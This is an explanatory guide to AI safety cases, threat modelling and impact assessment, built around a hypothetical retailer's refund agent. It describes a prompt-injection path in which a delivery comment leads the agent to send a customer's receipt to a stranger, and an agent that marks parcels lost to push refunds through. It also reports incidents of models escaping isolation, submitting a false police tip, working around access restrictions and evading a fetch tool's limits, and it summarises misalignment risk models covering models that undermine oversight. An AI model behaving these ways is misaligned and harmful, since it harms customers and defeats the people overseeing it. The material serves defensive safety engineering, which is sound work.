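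This defeater stays open. The retailer records who is responsible for it, what would settle it (an estimate of how many accounts thieves control) and a date. Until it is settled, the retailer can't justify making the claim at 95% confidence. It could narrow the claim to disclosures to people who aren't signed in to the victim's account, but a customer who reads "another customer's data" would probably expect the claim to cover thieves. A better interim step might be to stop the agent from stating addresses, since few honest customers need to ask for their own.

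### Evidence that shares an assumption

Several items of evidence that are inconclusive alone can be conclusive together only if each could be wrong without the others being wrong too.

For claim 1.1, about payments, suppose the retailer has tested the agent with simulated customers, hired a security firm to attack it, and reviewed a month of conversations from a pilot. All three checks came back clean. Suppose also that an agent under the limit always gets a clean result, while an agent over the limit gets one a third of the time. (The numbers are invented.) A reviewer who starts out 50% confident that the agent is under the limit should move to 75% after one clean result. If the checks are independent, an agent over the limit would pass all three only one time in 27, and the reviewer can move to 96%.

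But suppose the same AI model searched the transcripts for unauthorised payments in all three checks. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance that this grader can't recognise the kind of bad payment an agent over the limit would make, such as a refund on an order the customer had already charged back through the bank. If it can't, all three checks would come back clean however bad the agent was.

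To keep the comparison fair, each check can stay exactly as strong as before when taken alone. If the grader works, an agent over the limit now slips past each check one time in nine, so its overall chance of passing one check is still a third:

0.25 + 0.75 × 1/9 = 1/3

Its chance of passing all three is much higher than one in 27:

0.25 + 0.75 × (1/9)³ ≈ 0.251

The reviewer's probability that the agent is under the limit is now 1 / (1 + 0.251), or 80%. That is only slightly higher than the 75% from a single check, and a hundred more checks with the same grader would not raise it above 80%.

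Fairly weak evidence that doesn't depend on the grader would help more. Suppose an accountant compares refunds with bank records, and this check misses half of the agents that are over the limit. A clean result would raise the 80% to about 89%. The retailer could also test the grader by having people read a few hundred transcripts that include deliberately planted bad payments. In either case, somebody has to notice the shared assumption first, which is easier if each argument has its assumptions listed beside it.

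### Assurance 2.0, the BIG argument and reusable templates

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter form of assurance case in *Assurance 2.0: A Manifesto* (2020). They want the reader's confidence to be "indefeasible", meaning that nobody can think of a credible, unresolved doubt that would change the decision, so they want each argument to be deductive wherever possible. In a deductive argument, if the subclaims are true, the claim above them must be true. The writer fills any gap with a "side-claim", which must also be supported.

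In the refund agent's case, the missing side-claim was "no other route brings customers' data to the agent". If someone had been required to write it down and find evidence for it, they would probably have noticed the courier's system sooner. Bloomfield and Rushby also weigh evidence by how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false, as the reviewer's percentages do above. They keep defeaters in the case after someone has answered them, and they require a judgement on any remaining doubts. The doubt raised by the stolen passwords would fail that judgement because it is large enough to invalidate its branch of the case.

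The deductive standard suits the database rule much better than it suits the agent's decisions about who deserves a refund. Those decisions come from a language model, and nobody can derive its behaviour from its design. For claim 1.1, the retailer can write out every deductive step and still have an important subclaim that rests on testing.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) focuses more on what the case covers. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The paper argues that a case should consider the whole system and weigh safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. For example, the retailer could deal with the stolen passwords by asking every customer for a code sent to their phone. That would stop many thieves, but it would also shut out customers who had changed their number or who share a phone. A case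 that counted only disclosures would leave out the harm to those customers.

Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, offer something closer to a kit. They classify the claims, arguments and evidence that appear in AI safety cases, and provide templates for putting them together. Their four patterns are for situations that older safety cases handle badly:

- developers discover what a system can do only by testing it
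- no right answer exists to mark the system against, so it has to be compared with whatever came before
- the system keeps changing after approval
- the decision depends on whether a risk crosses a threshold

The refund agent fits at least the last three. A template could save the retailer weeks and remind it of evidence it had forgotten. It could also become a form to fill in, with many of the problems of a checklist. The paper's case study of a government system for evaluating tenders shows that the templates are usable, but not that they lead to safer systems. No template would have included the courier's system, which came up because an engineer knew how parcel tracking worked.

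### Safety cases at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a 186-page risk report in August 2026. Its section on misalignment (roughly, a model acting against its developer's intentions) is one of the fullest public examples of a safety argument built from claims and subclaims. A post on the forum LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, sets out its structure. The section covers two of the company's most capable models and eight pathways to catastrophe, such as a model hiding flaws in code to help a future model, or copying itself to computers outside the company. Under the conclusion that the risk is low there are eight claims:

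1. The models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without leaving evidence.
2. The misalignment that Anthropic already knows about is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.
3. Severe misalignment that shows up across many situations, and that Anthropic has missed, is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from severe misalignment that appears only in particular situations is low.
5. Anthropic would probably limit the harm from the kinds of misalignment in claims 2 and 4.
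6. It is "somewhat" likely to limit the harm from the kind in claim 3.
7. The eight pathways cover the danger well enough.
8. The risk that somebody deliberately builds in misalignment is low.

This format lets readers dispute a specific part of the argument. Part of claim 5, for example, is a chain of four steps: a misaligned model would try to do harm more than once, many of its attempts would happen where Anthropic monitors, the monitoring would catch at least one, and the company would then act in time. Anthropic gives evidence for each step, but the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single step. If, for illustration, each step had a 90% chance of holding given the previous ones, the whole chain would hold about 66% of the time.

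Claim 1 is a shared assumption of the kind that limited the refund agent's three checks. Much of the support for claims 3 and 4 is that Anthropic has looked for severe misalignment and not found it. That counts for a lot if the models are bad at hiding and for very little if they are good at it. If claim 1 failed, several others would weaken together, however much evidence each had of its own. Anthropic at least states the assumption as a claim and argues for it, so critics know where to concentrate. (METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, also judged the risk low, but mainly because of the limits of what the models can do.)

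Anthropic has also revised its case in response to bad news. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then said it was less confident in its subclaim that this sort of misalignment would be easy to detect and would not arise unless somebody trained a model to have it. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its overall risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The claims are not quantified, though, so it is hard to say what evidence would have raised the rating to "moderate".

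OpenAI came to safety cases later, in September 2026, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of a certain kind on their most advanced models. Ideally, these documents would amount to safety cases, which the company described as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the safeguards the company uses from training to release, such as isolating models and monitoring what they do.

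According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI reviews both a model and its safeguards before moving it from research to staff use, and again before releasing it to the public. If the evidence falls short, the company may stop training or withhold the model. OpenAI had also claimed that isolation alone would contain a capable model. The break-in at Hugging Face disproved this, so the company now adds monitoring and other layers of protection. A retailer with a release date can adopt the most important part of this process by deciding in advance that weak evidence will delay the launch.

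### Criticisms of safety cases

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is a prominent critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she warned of confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will find some, because even very dangerous systems work properly most of the time. She would rather engineers tried to show that the system is unsafe. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has made a similar complaint, discussed by Feakins and colleagues, about safety cases for advanced AI. He thinks that writing them makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

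Defeaters are the main reply to this bias, because they require somebody to attack the case and they keep the attacks on record. This is a real improvement, but it doesn't remove the bias if the people who wrote the case also choose the defeaters, since they will tend to think of ones they can answer. Both of the refund agent's defeaters came from other teams. When a case has twenty defeaters, all answered, a reviewer should ask who came up with them. Leveson's point also applies to the order of the work, because a team that looks for ways the agent could cause harm before it drafts any claims has less to defend.

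The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the Nimrod's safety case only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Almost everyone involved had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm it. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open. The case missed the serious danger of fuel reaching very hot pipes, which Haddon-Cave concluded a careful one would have caught.

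So the Nimrod is evidence against bad safety cases and, if Haddon-Cave was right about what a careful one would have found, some evidence for good ones. He wanted to keep the practice but make the documents shorter and rename them "risk cases", so that nobody would start by assuming the system was safe. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. A reviewer can usefully ask what the organisation changed because of its case. The retailer can point to the courier lookup. If an organisation changed nothing, either the system was already excellent or, more commonly, the case was only paperwork.

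Hardly anyone has good evidence on whether safety cases reduce harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Buhl and colleagues, recommends them to developers and governments but concedes that there is little empirical evidence that they work. It responds that such evidence is hard to get and that most practitioners consider safety cases effective. The evidence is indeed hard to get, because major accidents are rare and an industry that adopts safety cases usually changes other things at the same time. But the practitioners' opinion is weak support, because people who write safety cases for a living are not neutral about them. Surgeons compared death rates before and after they adopted their checklist, though the results disagreed. Until someone does similar work on safety cases, the strongest argument for one is that it lets an outsider find the weak step in the reasoning, as happened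 with the courier's system. That is valuable, but nobody can say how many accidents it prevents.

Feakins and colleagues accept safety cases in general but argue that much of the work on advanced AI uses the name and leaves out most of the method. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and maintain it until they retire the system. AI researchers have mostly written cases for release, arguing that a finished model is safe because tests found no serious problems. But an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and testing only confirms them. Feakins and colleagues call the likely result of the AI approach "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made.

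Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that some AI researchers already discuss the earlier stages, but find the discussion thin. Lee and colleagues stress that developers discover what a large model can do only after they have trained it, so a case that starts at the design stage can't list abilities that nobody has predicted. A case for a model therefore has to rely more on testing than a case for an engine does. It should still include the decisions that developers control, such as what data to train on and when to stop. OpenAI's proposal for safety documents during training partly answers the criticism.

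The retailer is in an easier position than either company because it trains no model and makes nearly all of its important decisions before launch, including what the agent can read, how much it can pay and which system checks the request. If it starts the assurance case while making those decisions, closing the courier route takes an afternoon. Finding the route a week before launch would mean a delay, and someone will be tempted to argue that the route doesn't matter.

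Feakins and colleagues also insist that a case should rest on a systematic search for hazards. The refund agent's case doesn't yet. Its writers listed the two routes they could think of and learned of the third because one engineer happened to remember it.

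## Threat modelling: finding how the agent could cause harm

Threat modelling is the systematic search for hazards that the retailer's assurance case still lacks. It produces a threat model, a written account of how harm could occur. Security engineers have written threat models for ordinary software for decades, usually with an attacker in mind. An agent needs a wider search because it can do harm even when nobody is attacking it.

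The work goes in this order:

1. Draw the system and mark its boundaries of trust.
2. List what the agent can read, change and send.
3. List the possible sources of harm.
4. Trace each path from a source to a harm.
5. Record the safeguard on each path.
6. State what evidence would show that the safeguard works.

A threat model that starts from the safeguards a team has already built tends to contain only the threats that those safeguards stop.

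### Drawing the system

The drawing of the refund agent fits on one page, with a box for each person or system and an arrow for each exchange between them. A customer types into the chat window. Software sends the message and the retailer's instructions to a model on the developer's servers. The model's output can trigger a search of the order database, a query to the courier, a refund through the payment system, or a transfer to a member of staff.

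A trust boundary is a line on the drawing where information passes between parts that different people control or that have different permissions. Customers' messages cross one, because anyone can type anything. Data returned by the courier's system also crosses one. Each boundary needs a check that the sender can't influence, such as the database rule that attaches the signed-in customer's number to every request.

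The model can't be that check, because of prompt injection. This is text in something the agent reads, such as an email or a webpage, that the agent follows as if it were an instruction from its user. A clerk who opens a letter saying "ignore your manager and send me the files" knows that it came in the post, but a language model receives the retailer's instructions, the customer's message and the courier's data as one sequence of text. Labels mark where each part came from, and training models to use the labels makes them less likely to follow instructions from the wrong source, but doesn't rule it out. A cautious retailer will therefore trust the model's output no more than the least trustworthy text that went into it.

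### What the agent can read, change and send

This list should come from the live system's settings, since the project plan describes what somebody intended months ago. For the refund agent it looks like this:

- Read: customers' messages, the signed-in customer's orders, and the courier's tracking data, including comments that drivers or neighbours leave about a delivery.
- Change: the status of an order, such as "returned" or "lost", and the customer's contact details.
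- Send: replies in the chat, refunds of up to $200 per order, transfers to staff, and a receipt for each refund, which goes to any email address the agent supplies.

Two of these entries surprise the team. The agent can change contact details because somebody copied its database account from the one human clerks use. This permission is excessive, meaning none of the agent's tasks requires it. Such permissions seem to be common. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes agents as attractive targets because they "commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts". OWASP, a software security non-profit, recommends a principle of "least agency", which the security company Aikido summarises as giving agents only the autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. The retailer can apply this principle by naming the task that needs each permission. Nobody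 can name a task that requires changing contact details, so the retailer removes that permission.

The other surprise is that the refund tool could email a receipt containing the signed-in customer's data to a stranger, because it has an optional field for the email address. The engineer who went through the agent's tools was looking for ways that another customer's data could get in. The receipt undermines part of the assurance case because the argument under claim 1.2 depended on an unwritten assumption that only the signed-in customer would see what the agent sent.

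Permissions that are harmless separately can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose the retailer had restricted receipts to the address on the customer's account but left the agent able to change that address. The agent could then change the address and send the receipt there, and neither step would break a rule. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) concludes from other researchers' work that instructions and fixed permissions are not enough for systems like this, because whether an action is acceptable can depend on the steps before it.

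### Where harm could come from

The refund agent has at least six possible sources of harm.

- An outside attacker needs no account with the retailer, only a way to write something that the agent will read, such as a comment on a delivery.
- The user may be the one cheating. A customer can lie to the agent, or try to convince it that the refund policy says something else.
- Honest error requires no bad intent from anyone. The double payment after a timeout is an example.
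- The agent's own conduct is a source of harm when it pursues its task by means that nobody wanted. If the policy forbids a refund and the customer is upset, the agent might mark the parcel as lost so that the refund goes through.
- Other agents can pass on mistakes. The retailer's warehouse might use one to report which returns have arrived.
- Suppliers, including the model's developer and the courier, can change their systems without telling the retailer.

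It helps to set these six sources in a grid against the five things the agent can still change or send: order status, replies, refunds, transfers and receipts. Many of the 30 cells will be empty, but someone has to consider each one before writing "none". Filling in the cell for "outside attacker" and "receipt" would have exposed the problem with the email address.

The same harm can appear in several cells and need a different safeguard in each. A retailer loses the same amount whether it pays a customer twice because of a timeout or because the customer keeps lying. A fix in the payment system prevents every double payment caused by a timeout, but it may not stop a dishonest customer from getting refunds on two different orders.

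### From a path to a safeguard and its evidence

A path should be specific enough that someone could point to the step where it breaks. The path through the receipt has five steps. An outsider leaves a comment on a customer's delivery that contains an instruction. The customer asks for a refund, and the agent looks up the parcel. The agent follows the instruction in the comment. It issues the refund and enters the outsider's email address for the receipt. The outsider learns the customer's name, address and purchases from the receipt.

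Blocking any one step is enough, so the retailer can choose the step where a block is most reliable. It could tell the agent to ignore instructions in comments, which would work most of the time. It could stop passing comments to the agent, which would work until somebody added another free-text field. Or it could change the refund tool so that receipts go only to the address on the account, whatever the agent enters. The retailer adopts this last safeguard because it works even if the agent has been completely fooled. The retailer also stops passing comments to the agent, since the agent doesn't need them.

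Koch and Wellbrock offer four questions for deciding where a rule belongs:

- Can software observe the event before it happens, or as it happens?
- Is the rule clear enough for a program to apply?
- Can the program step in early enough to reduce the risk without ruining the task?
- If enforcement fails, can somebody reconstruct from the logs what happened?

The limit of $200 per order passes all four questions, so it belongs in the payment system. "Refund only items that really arrived broken" fails the first question because none of the retailer's software can check the vase's condition, so the retailer has to check a sample of these refunds afterwards. "Treat upset customers fairly" fails the second, so people will have to judge it. Koch and Wellbrock derived their questions from 24 sources they selected and ran no experiments. The questions are useful for sorting rules, but nobody has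 shown that they prevent harm.

With the safeguards in place, the retailer's threat model might include these six paths:

| Path to harm | Source | Safeguard | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comment on a delivery leads the agent to send a receipt to a stranger | Outside attacker | The refund tool sends receipts only to the address on the account | Requests sent straight to the tool with other addresses, and a log showing where each receipt went |
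| A customer talks the agent into a refund that the policy forbids | User | The payment system checks dates, amounts and earlier refunds, and the agent judges the rest | Attempts by skilled testers, with a count of the refunds issued |
| The payment system times out and the agent pays twice | Honest error | Each refund has a unique reference, and the payment system rejects repeats | Timeouts that engineers force in a copy of the system, followed by a count of payments |
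| The agent marks a parcel as lost to get a refund through | The agent's own conduct | Only the courier's system can mark a parcel as lost | The live permission settings, and failed attempts to change the status through the agent's account |
| A warehouse agent wrongly reports that a return has arrived | Other agents | The payment system requires a scan of the returned parcel | False reports that testers send, and a comparison of past refunds with scans |
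| The developer updates the model and it follows the policy less well | Supplier | The retailer uses a fixed version and tests any new one before switching | The version number in the log of each conversation, and test results for that version |

Most of the safeguards in the table are ordinary code, and the retailer can test them without involving the model. But the safeguard against customers talking the agent into a refund relies partly on the model's judgement, so the evidence has to be a measured failure rate, and the retailer will need many attempts to measure a low rate.

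Testers must also check what the agent does as well as what it writes. Koch and Wellbrock cite research showing that a model's refusal in text doesn't reliably carry over to its use of tools. An agent might write "I'm sorry, I can't refund that" and issue the refund anyway, and a tester who reads only the chat would count this as a successful refusal.

The table also has to be consistent with the rest of the case. A thief with a customer's password could change the email address on the account, ask for a refund and receive the receipt. The retailer therefore removes the postal address from receipts, just as it had already stopped the agent from stating addresses in the chat. The number of accounts that thieves control is still unknown.

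### What the main methods find and miss

The grid is a rough version of several more careful published methods. These methods have different starting points, which largely determine what an analyst will overlook.

STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, is an acronym for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it took place), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining permissions one shouldn't have). The analyst considers which of the six could apply to each box and arrow in the drawing. For the refund agent, spoofing covers the thief with a stolen password, and information disclosure covers the receipt. Considering repudiation leads the retailer to check whether its logs could prove why the agent made a payment, which it might otherwise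 forget to do.

Prompt injection fits into STRIDE as tampering or elevation of privilege, but an analyst who had never heard of it might not think of it from those categories. STRIDE is also weak at identifying harm that involves no attacker. When the agent pays twice after a timeout, for example, nobody has impersonated anyone, tampered with anything or gained a permission. Zenity, which sells security for agents and so has a commercial interest, argues that traditional threat models were built on the assumption that people start workflows and applications stay the same. The point about fixed applications is fair, because an agent chooses the order of its own steps. The arrows on the diagram show which exchanges are possible but give little indication of which sequences will occur.

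System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, starts from losses and actions. Nancy Leveson, the critic of safety cases, developed it, and she and John Thomas set it out in their *STPA Handbook* (2018). The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, then draws who or what controls what. For every action that a controller can take, the analyst considers four ways it could be unsafe:

- the controller doesn't take the action when it should
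- it takes the action when it shouldn't
- it acts too early, too late or in the wrong order
- it stops too soon or carries on too long

Finally, the analyst works out what could lead to each unsafe action. The agent might issue a refund too early, before the return arrives, because of the warehouse agent's false report. It might issue a refund the customer isn't owed because it has the wrong information about the payment system, for example when a payment went through but the confirmation didn't. An analyst using STPA therefore finds the double payment without assuming that any component is broken, whereas one using STRIDE would probably miss it.

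STPA is time-consuming, and it works less well when the controller is a language model. An analyst can work out what information a valve controller has and how it will respond, but can't derive a language model's response from the information it has. STPA also gives little help in identifying the tricks attackers use, although William Young and Leveson proposed a version for security. An analyst could correctly write "the agent issues a refund because of misleading text" without knowing where such text might come from.

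Lists of known problems are better for that. OWASP released the 2026 edition of its list for agents on 9 December 2025, according to the security company NeuralTrust, and it covers ten categories of risk. The categories on FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* page include "agent goal hijack", which covers most prompt injection, as well as supply chain vulnerabilities, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents, and exploiting people's trust in agents. The list also includes risks other than attacks, such as rogue agents and failures that spread from one system to another.

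NeuralTrust writes that every risk on the list has a documented incident behind it. That makes the list practical, but it also means that a problem usually has to happen to somebody before it is added. The list is also limited to ten risks, so it leaves out any that ranked lower. And its categories are too broad to show how a particular agent could cause harm. "Agent goal hijack" applies to nearly every agent that reads outside text, but the retailer still had to find out for itself that the refund tool had an optional email field.

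ATLAS is much more detailed. Its 2026.07 release sorts attackers' methods under 16 tactics, from reconnaissance to impact, and labels each method as feasible, demonstrated or realised. Roughly, these labels mean that researchers have shown the method can work, that someone has demonstrated it on a realistic system, or that real attackers have used it. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) recommends ATLAS as a shared vocabulary because, in its experience, teams without one often overlook security risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". MITRE (2026) has also used ATLAS to study OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. It mapped patterns of attack on OpenClaw to ATLAS and identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. These are good places for safeguards because blocking one technique can close several attack paths.

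But all 16 tactics describe something an adversary is trying to do. A team that used only ATLAS could describe very well how criminals might attack the refund agent, yet miss timeouts or an agent that marks parcels as lost to please a customer.

For a system as small as the refund agent, a sensible approach is to apply STRIDE to the drawing and STPA to the actions that move money or data, then check the results against the OWASP list. ATLAS becomes more useful when testers plan their attacks.

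### The completeness problem

A threat model can show that the retailer has dealt with every path to harm on its list, but not that the list is complete. Any path missing from the list has no safeguard or test.

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia Police Department website. The model was "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages", according to the company's report, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic had told it never to log in, buy anything, open an account, enter personal data or submit anything "destructive", but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". In the tip, the model claimed to remember a person in the area who fitted the description. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that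 the webpage didn't describe anybody.

The police system flagged the tip as spam, and it never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The safeguard that worked belonged to the police, not Anthropic, and they had probably installed it to filter out junk.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the tip with other cases under four headings. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its webpage-fetching tool. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that the forms included 20 incomplete visa applications to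 the US State Department, none of which went any further. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact" and considers them much less severe than the unauthorised access its models gained during cybersecurity tests.

Anthropic's list of prohibitions was reasonable but limited. Most people would call a false murder tip destructive, so one of the prohibitions arguably covered it, but only if the model recognised that submitting a police form could have real consequences. A longer list would have helped in this case but still missed others, because there is no end to the things an agent shouldn't do on a random webpage.

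If permission is denied by default, the agent can do only what somebody has specifically approved, and the list of approved actions can be short. Under such a rule, Claude could have read any page but sent data only to sites that Anthropic had set up for testing. A list of what the agent can send, like the one in the retailer's threat model, would also have included "submit a form", and an analyst using STPA would then have asked when submitting one is unsafe.

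The drawback is that an agent that can't submit forms can't practise many of the tasks people want from it. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought clearer limits on the tasks might have avoided some of the failures, but also acknowledged that Claude gets ambiguous tasks every day in real use. The company has since turned off live internet access for its internal tests, according to Stan. This is the strictest form of default denial. The retailer can't go that far, because an agent with no access to orders or payments can't issue refunds, but the retailer can approve four or five tools and block everything else.

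Even then, an approved action can cause harm. The retailer had approved the refund tool, but the problem was a field within it. Anthropic had given Claude a tool for fetching webpages, and Claude used permitted requests to get past the tool's limits. With default denial, people only have to look for ways that a few known actions could go wrong, rather than search endlessly. That is a large improvement, but they can still miss some.

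Anthropic has also published a safety argument with an omission. Its first risk report, in February 2026, left out the platforms on which contractors rate its models' answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how safety filters for biological weapons had been off on those platforms. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk. It nevertheless changed its rating for February from "very low" to "low", and said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. This was the right way to update, because an omission is also evidence about how thorough the search for risks was.

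Outside analysts can help estimate how much a search has missed. Suppose the retailer's team finds 20 paths and an analyst, working separately, finds 15, of which 12 are also on the team's list. Together they have 23. The analyst found 12 of the team's 20, or 60%. If the analyst also found 60% of all the paths that exist, the total is 15 / 0.6 = 25, so about two are still missing. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, and software engineers have applied the method to faults in code and designs.

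The estimate is probably too low because it assumes that all paths are equally easy to find and that the two searches are independent. In practice, both searchers find the obvious paths, which increases the overlap and makes the list look more complete than it is. If both had trained on the same OWASP list and would never think of ten other paths, the estimate would still be 25 when the true number was 35. An analyst from another field, such as someone who investigates refund fraud, may add more than a second security engineer. For the same reason, agreement between OWASP and ATLAS is weaker evidence that the retailer's list is complete than agreement between either one and STPA.

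Incident data is a further check because it includes things that nobody predicted. The retailer can go through public records, such as the AI Incident Database, and see whether its threat model contains a path like each relevant case. For example, Meta said the Instagram breach happened because code failed to check an email address against the one on the account. The refund tool had almost the same flaw, so the retailer could have found the receipt problem by comparing the two, without drawing anything.

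But incident records contain only what somebody noticed and reported, and even a very large search finds mainly what it was designed to find. After the unauthorised access in its cybersecurity tests, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Anthropic published that result on 9 September, and 19 days later it discovered the false police tip. The tip is consistent with the published result, since Anthropic considers it much less severe, but it shows that the search had not found everything that went wrong.

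The retailer should therefore include a separate claim in its assurance case that the threat model is complete, as Anthropic did when it argued that its eight pathways covered the danger well enough. The evidence for this claim would be the methods used, the analysts' separate lists, the incidents checked and the settings that block unapproved actions. The most important defeater would be a harmful action by the deployed agent that matched no path in the threat model. The retailer would then have to add the missing path, work out why its search missed it, and look for other paths it missed for the same reason.

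## Impact assessment: judging who would be harmed and how badly

The retailer's threat model covers the steps from an instruction hidden in a delivery comment to a receipt arriving in a stranger's inbox. An impact assessment covers the harm that could follow once the stranger reads the receipt. The retailer should judge how severe that harm is and whether anyone could undo it. It should also look at how the harm is distributed across groups, because a low average can hide severe harm to a few people.

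In threat modelling, the retailer assumes it will use the refund agent and looks for ways the agent could go wrong. The retailer can also conclude from an impact assessment that clerks should keep handling some or all of the conversations.

### The refund agent's harms

A first draft for the refund agent might look like this:

| Harm | Who bears it | How bad it is | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
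| The agent pays a refund it shouldn't | The retailer | At most $200 per order | Often, and the retailer can absorb the loss if not |
| The agent reveals a customer's purchases | The customer | Usually embarrassing, occasionally far worse, as when a parent learns of a pregnancy test | No |
| The agent reveals a customer's address | The customer and anyone who lives there | Usually nothing happens, but the worst case is violence | Only by moving house |
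| The agent refuses a refund it should pay | The customer | The price of the goods, which matters more to some people than to others | Yes, if the customer complains and a clerk looks again |

At the claimed limit of five harmful conversations a month, wrongful refunds would cost the retailer at most $1,000. If the agent revealed five addresses instead, the retailer might lose nothing that month, but one could belong to a woman who had moved to escape a violent partner. A single failure rate would be the same in both months, and would show an improvement if the agent went from five wrongful refunds a month to four disclosed addresses.

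The assurance case already gives disclosures a smaller allowance, of 2 in 100,000 conversations. At the retailer's volume, that still permits about 12 a year. If all 12 reveal an address and one recipient in 100 intends to harm the customer, the agent endangers somebody about once every eight years. But a person who tricks an agent into revealing an address probably wants that particular address, so the proportion of dangerous recipients may be higher. If it is one in four, the agent endangers somebody three times a year. The retailer has no data to determine which figure is closer.

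It therefore asks a domestic violence charity to read the draft. A caseworker points out that a former partner often knows the customer's password. The security team had thought of anyone logging in with a stolen password mainly as a fraudster, but that person may be the most dangerous one in the threat model. The caseworker also notices that the agent tells customers which shop is holding their parcel, which reveals where the customer is likely to be.

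The retailer had stopped the agent from stating addresses, but the agent still received them. Now the order database and the courier lookup leave out both addresses and collection points, so the agent has none to reveal. An assessment that looked only at the agent would have missed that the website's account page shows the same details to anyone with the password. The retailer has to change that page too.

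The retailer also splits the claim about disclosures, keeping the limit of 2 in 100,000 for disclosures of any kind and adding a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 for those that reveal where a customer lives or will be. The new limit allows an average of one such disclosure every 20 months. The retailer could never run enough test conversations to show a rate that low, so the new claim has to rest mainly on the agent not having the information.

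### Refunds that the agent wrongly refuses

The original claim doesn't count wrongful refusals. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses 1 in 100 of the 10,000 customers who ask for a refund each month, and the average refund is $40. Those 100 customers lose $4,000 between them, four times the most the retailer could lose on wrongful refunds at its limit. The safety claim is still true. It also gives the retailer a reason to refuse more people, because an agent that turns down every doubtful request makes fewer unauthorised payments.

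The wrongful refusals may also affect some groups of customers more than others. Suppose a tenth of the customers asking for refunds write in a second language, and the agent wrongly refuses 4% of them. They receive 40 of the 100 wrongful refusals, while the rate for everyone else is about 0.7%.

A clerk can reverse a refusal in minutes, so a refusal is much less serious than a disclosed address. But the customer has to ask, and customers who struggled to explain themselves to the agent may be the least likely to try again. The retailer therefore adds a link to a clerk under every refusal.

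The retailer writes a separate claim that the agent wrongly refuses fewer than 1 in 200 of the customers entitled to a refund, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those who write in a second language. It doesn't add refusals to the list of harmful actions because 100 a month would far exceed the limit of five.

The retailer still has to decide whether to use the agent at all. Most customers get a faster answer and the retailer saves on wages, while the danger from a disclosed address falls on a few people who gain no more than anyone else. It would be hard to justify that danger by adding up the time everyone saves. An easier question is whether the retailer could get nearly all of the benefit with much less danger. Here it can, because the agent doesn't need customers' addresses to issue refunds.

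### ISO/IEC 42005

The retailer did all this without a template, but several exist. The most general is ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard for any organisation that develops, provides or uses AI systems (ISO, 2025).

The final draft of ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025) sets out the process. The organisation decides when it needs an assessment, perhaps using a shorter version to identify high-risk systems. It sets the scope, assigns responsibilities and defines which uses count as sensitive. Then it carries out the assessment, analyses and records the results, gets them approved, and keeps them under review. It should reassess before changing the system's users, data or setting.

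The resulting document describes the system and its purpose, its data and models, where it will run, the people it affects, the benefits and harms that the organisation can reasonably foresee, and what it will do about them. The draft defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as misuse that results from the predictable behaviour of *intended* users. That covers a customer who lies about a vase but not an outsider who plants an instruction in a delivery comment, so the retailer should take its list of failures from the threat model.

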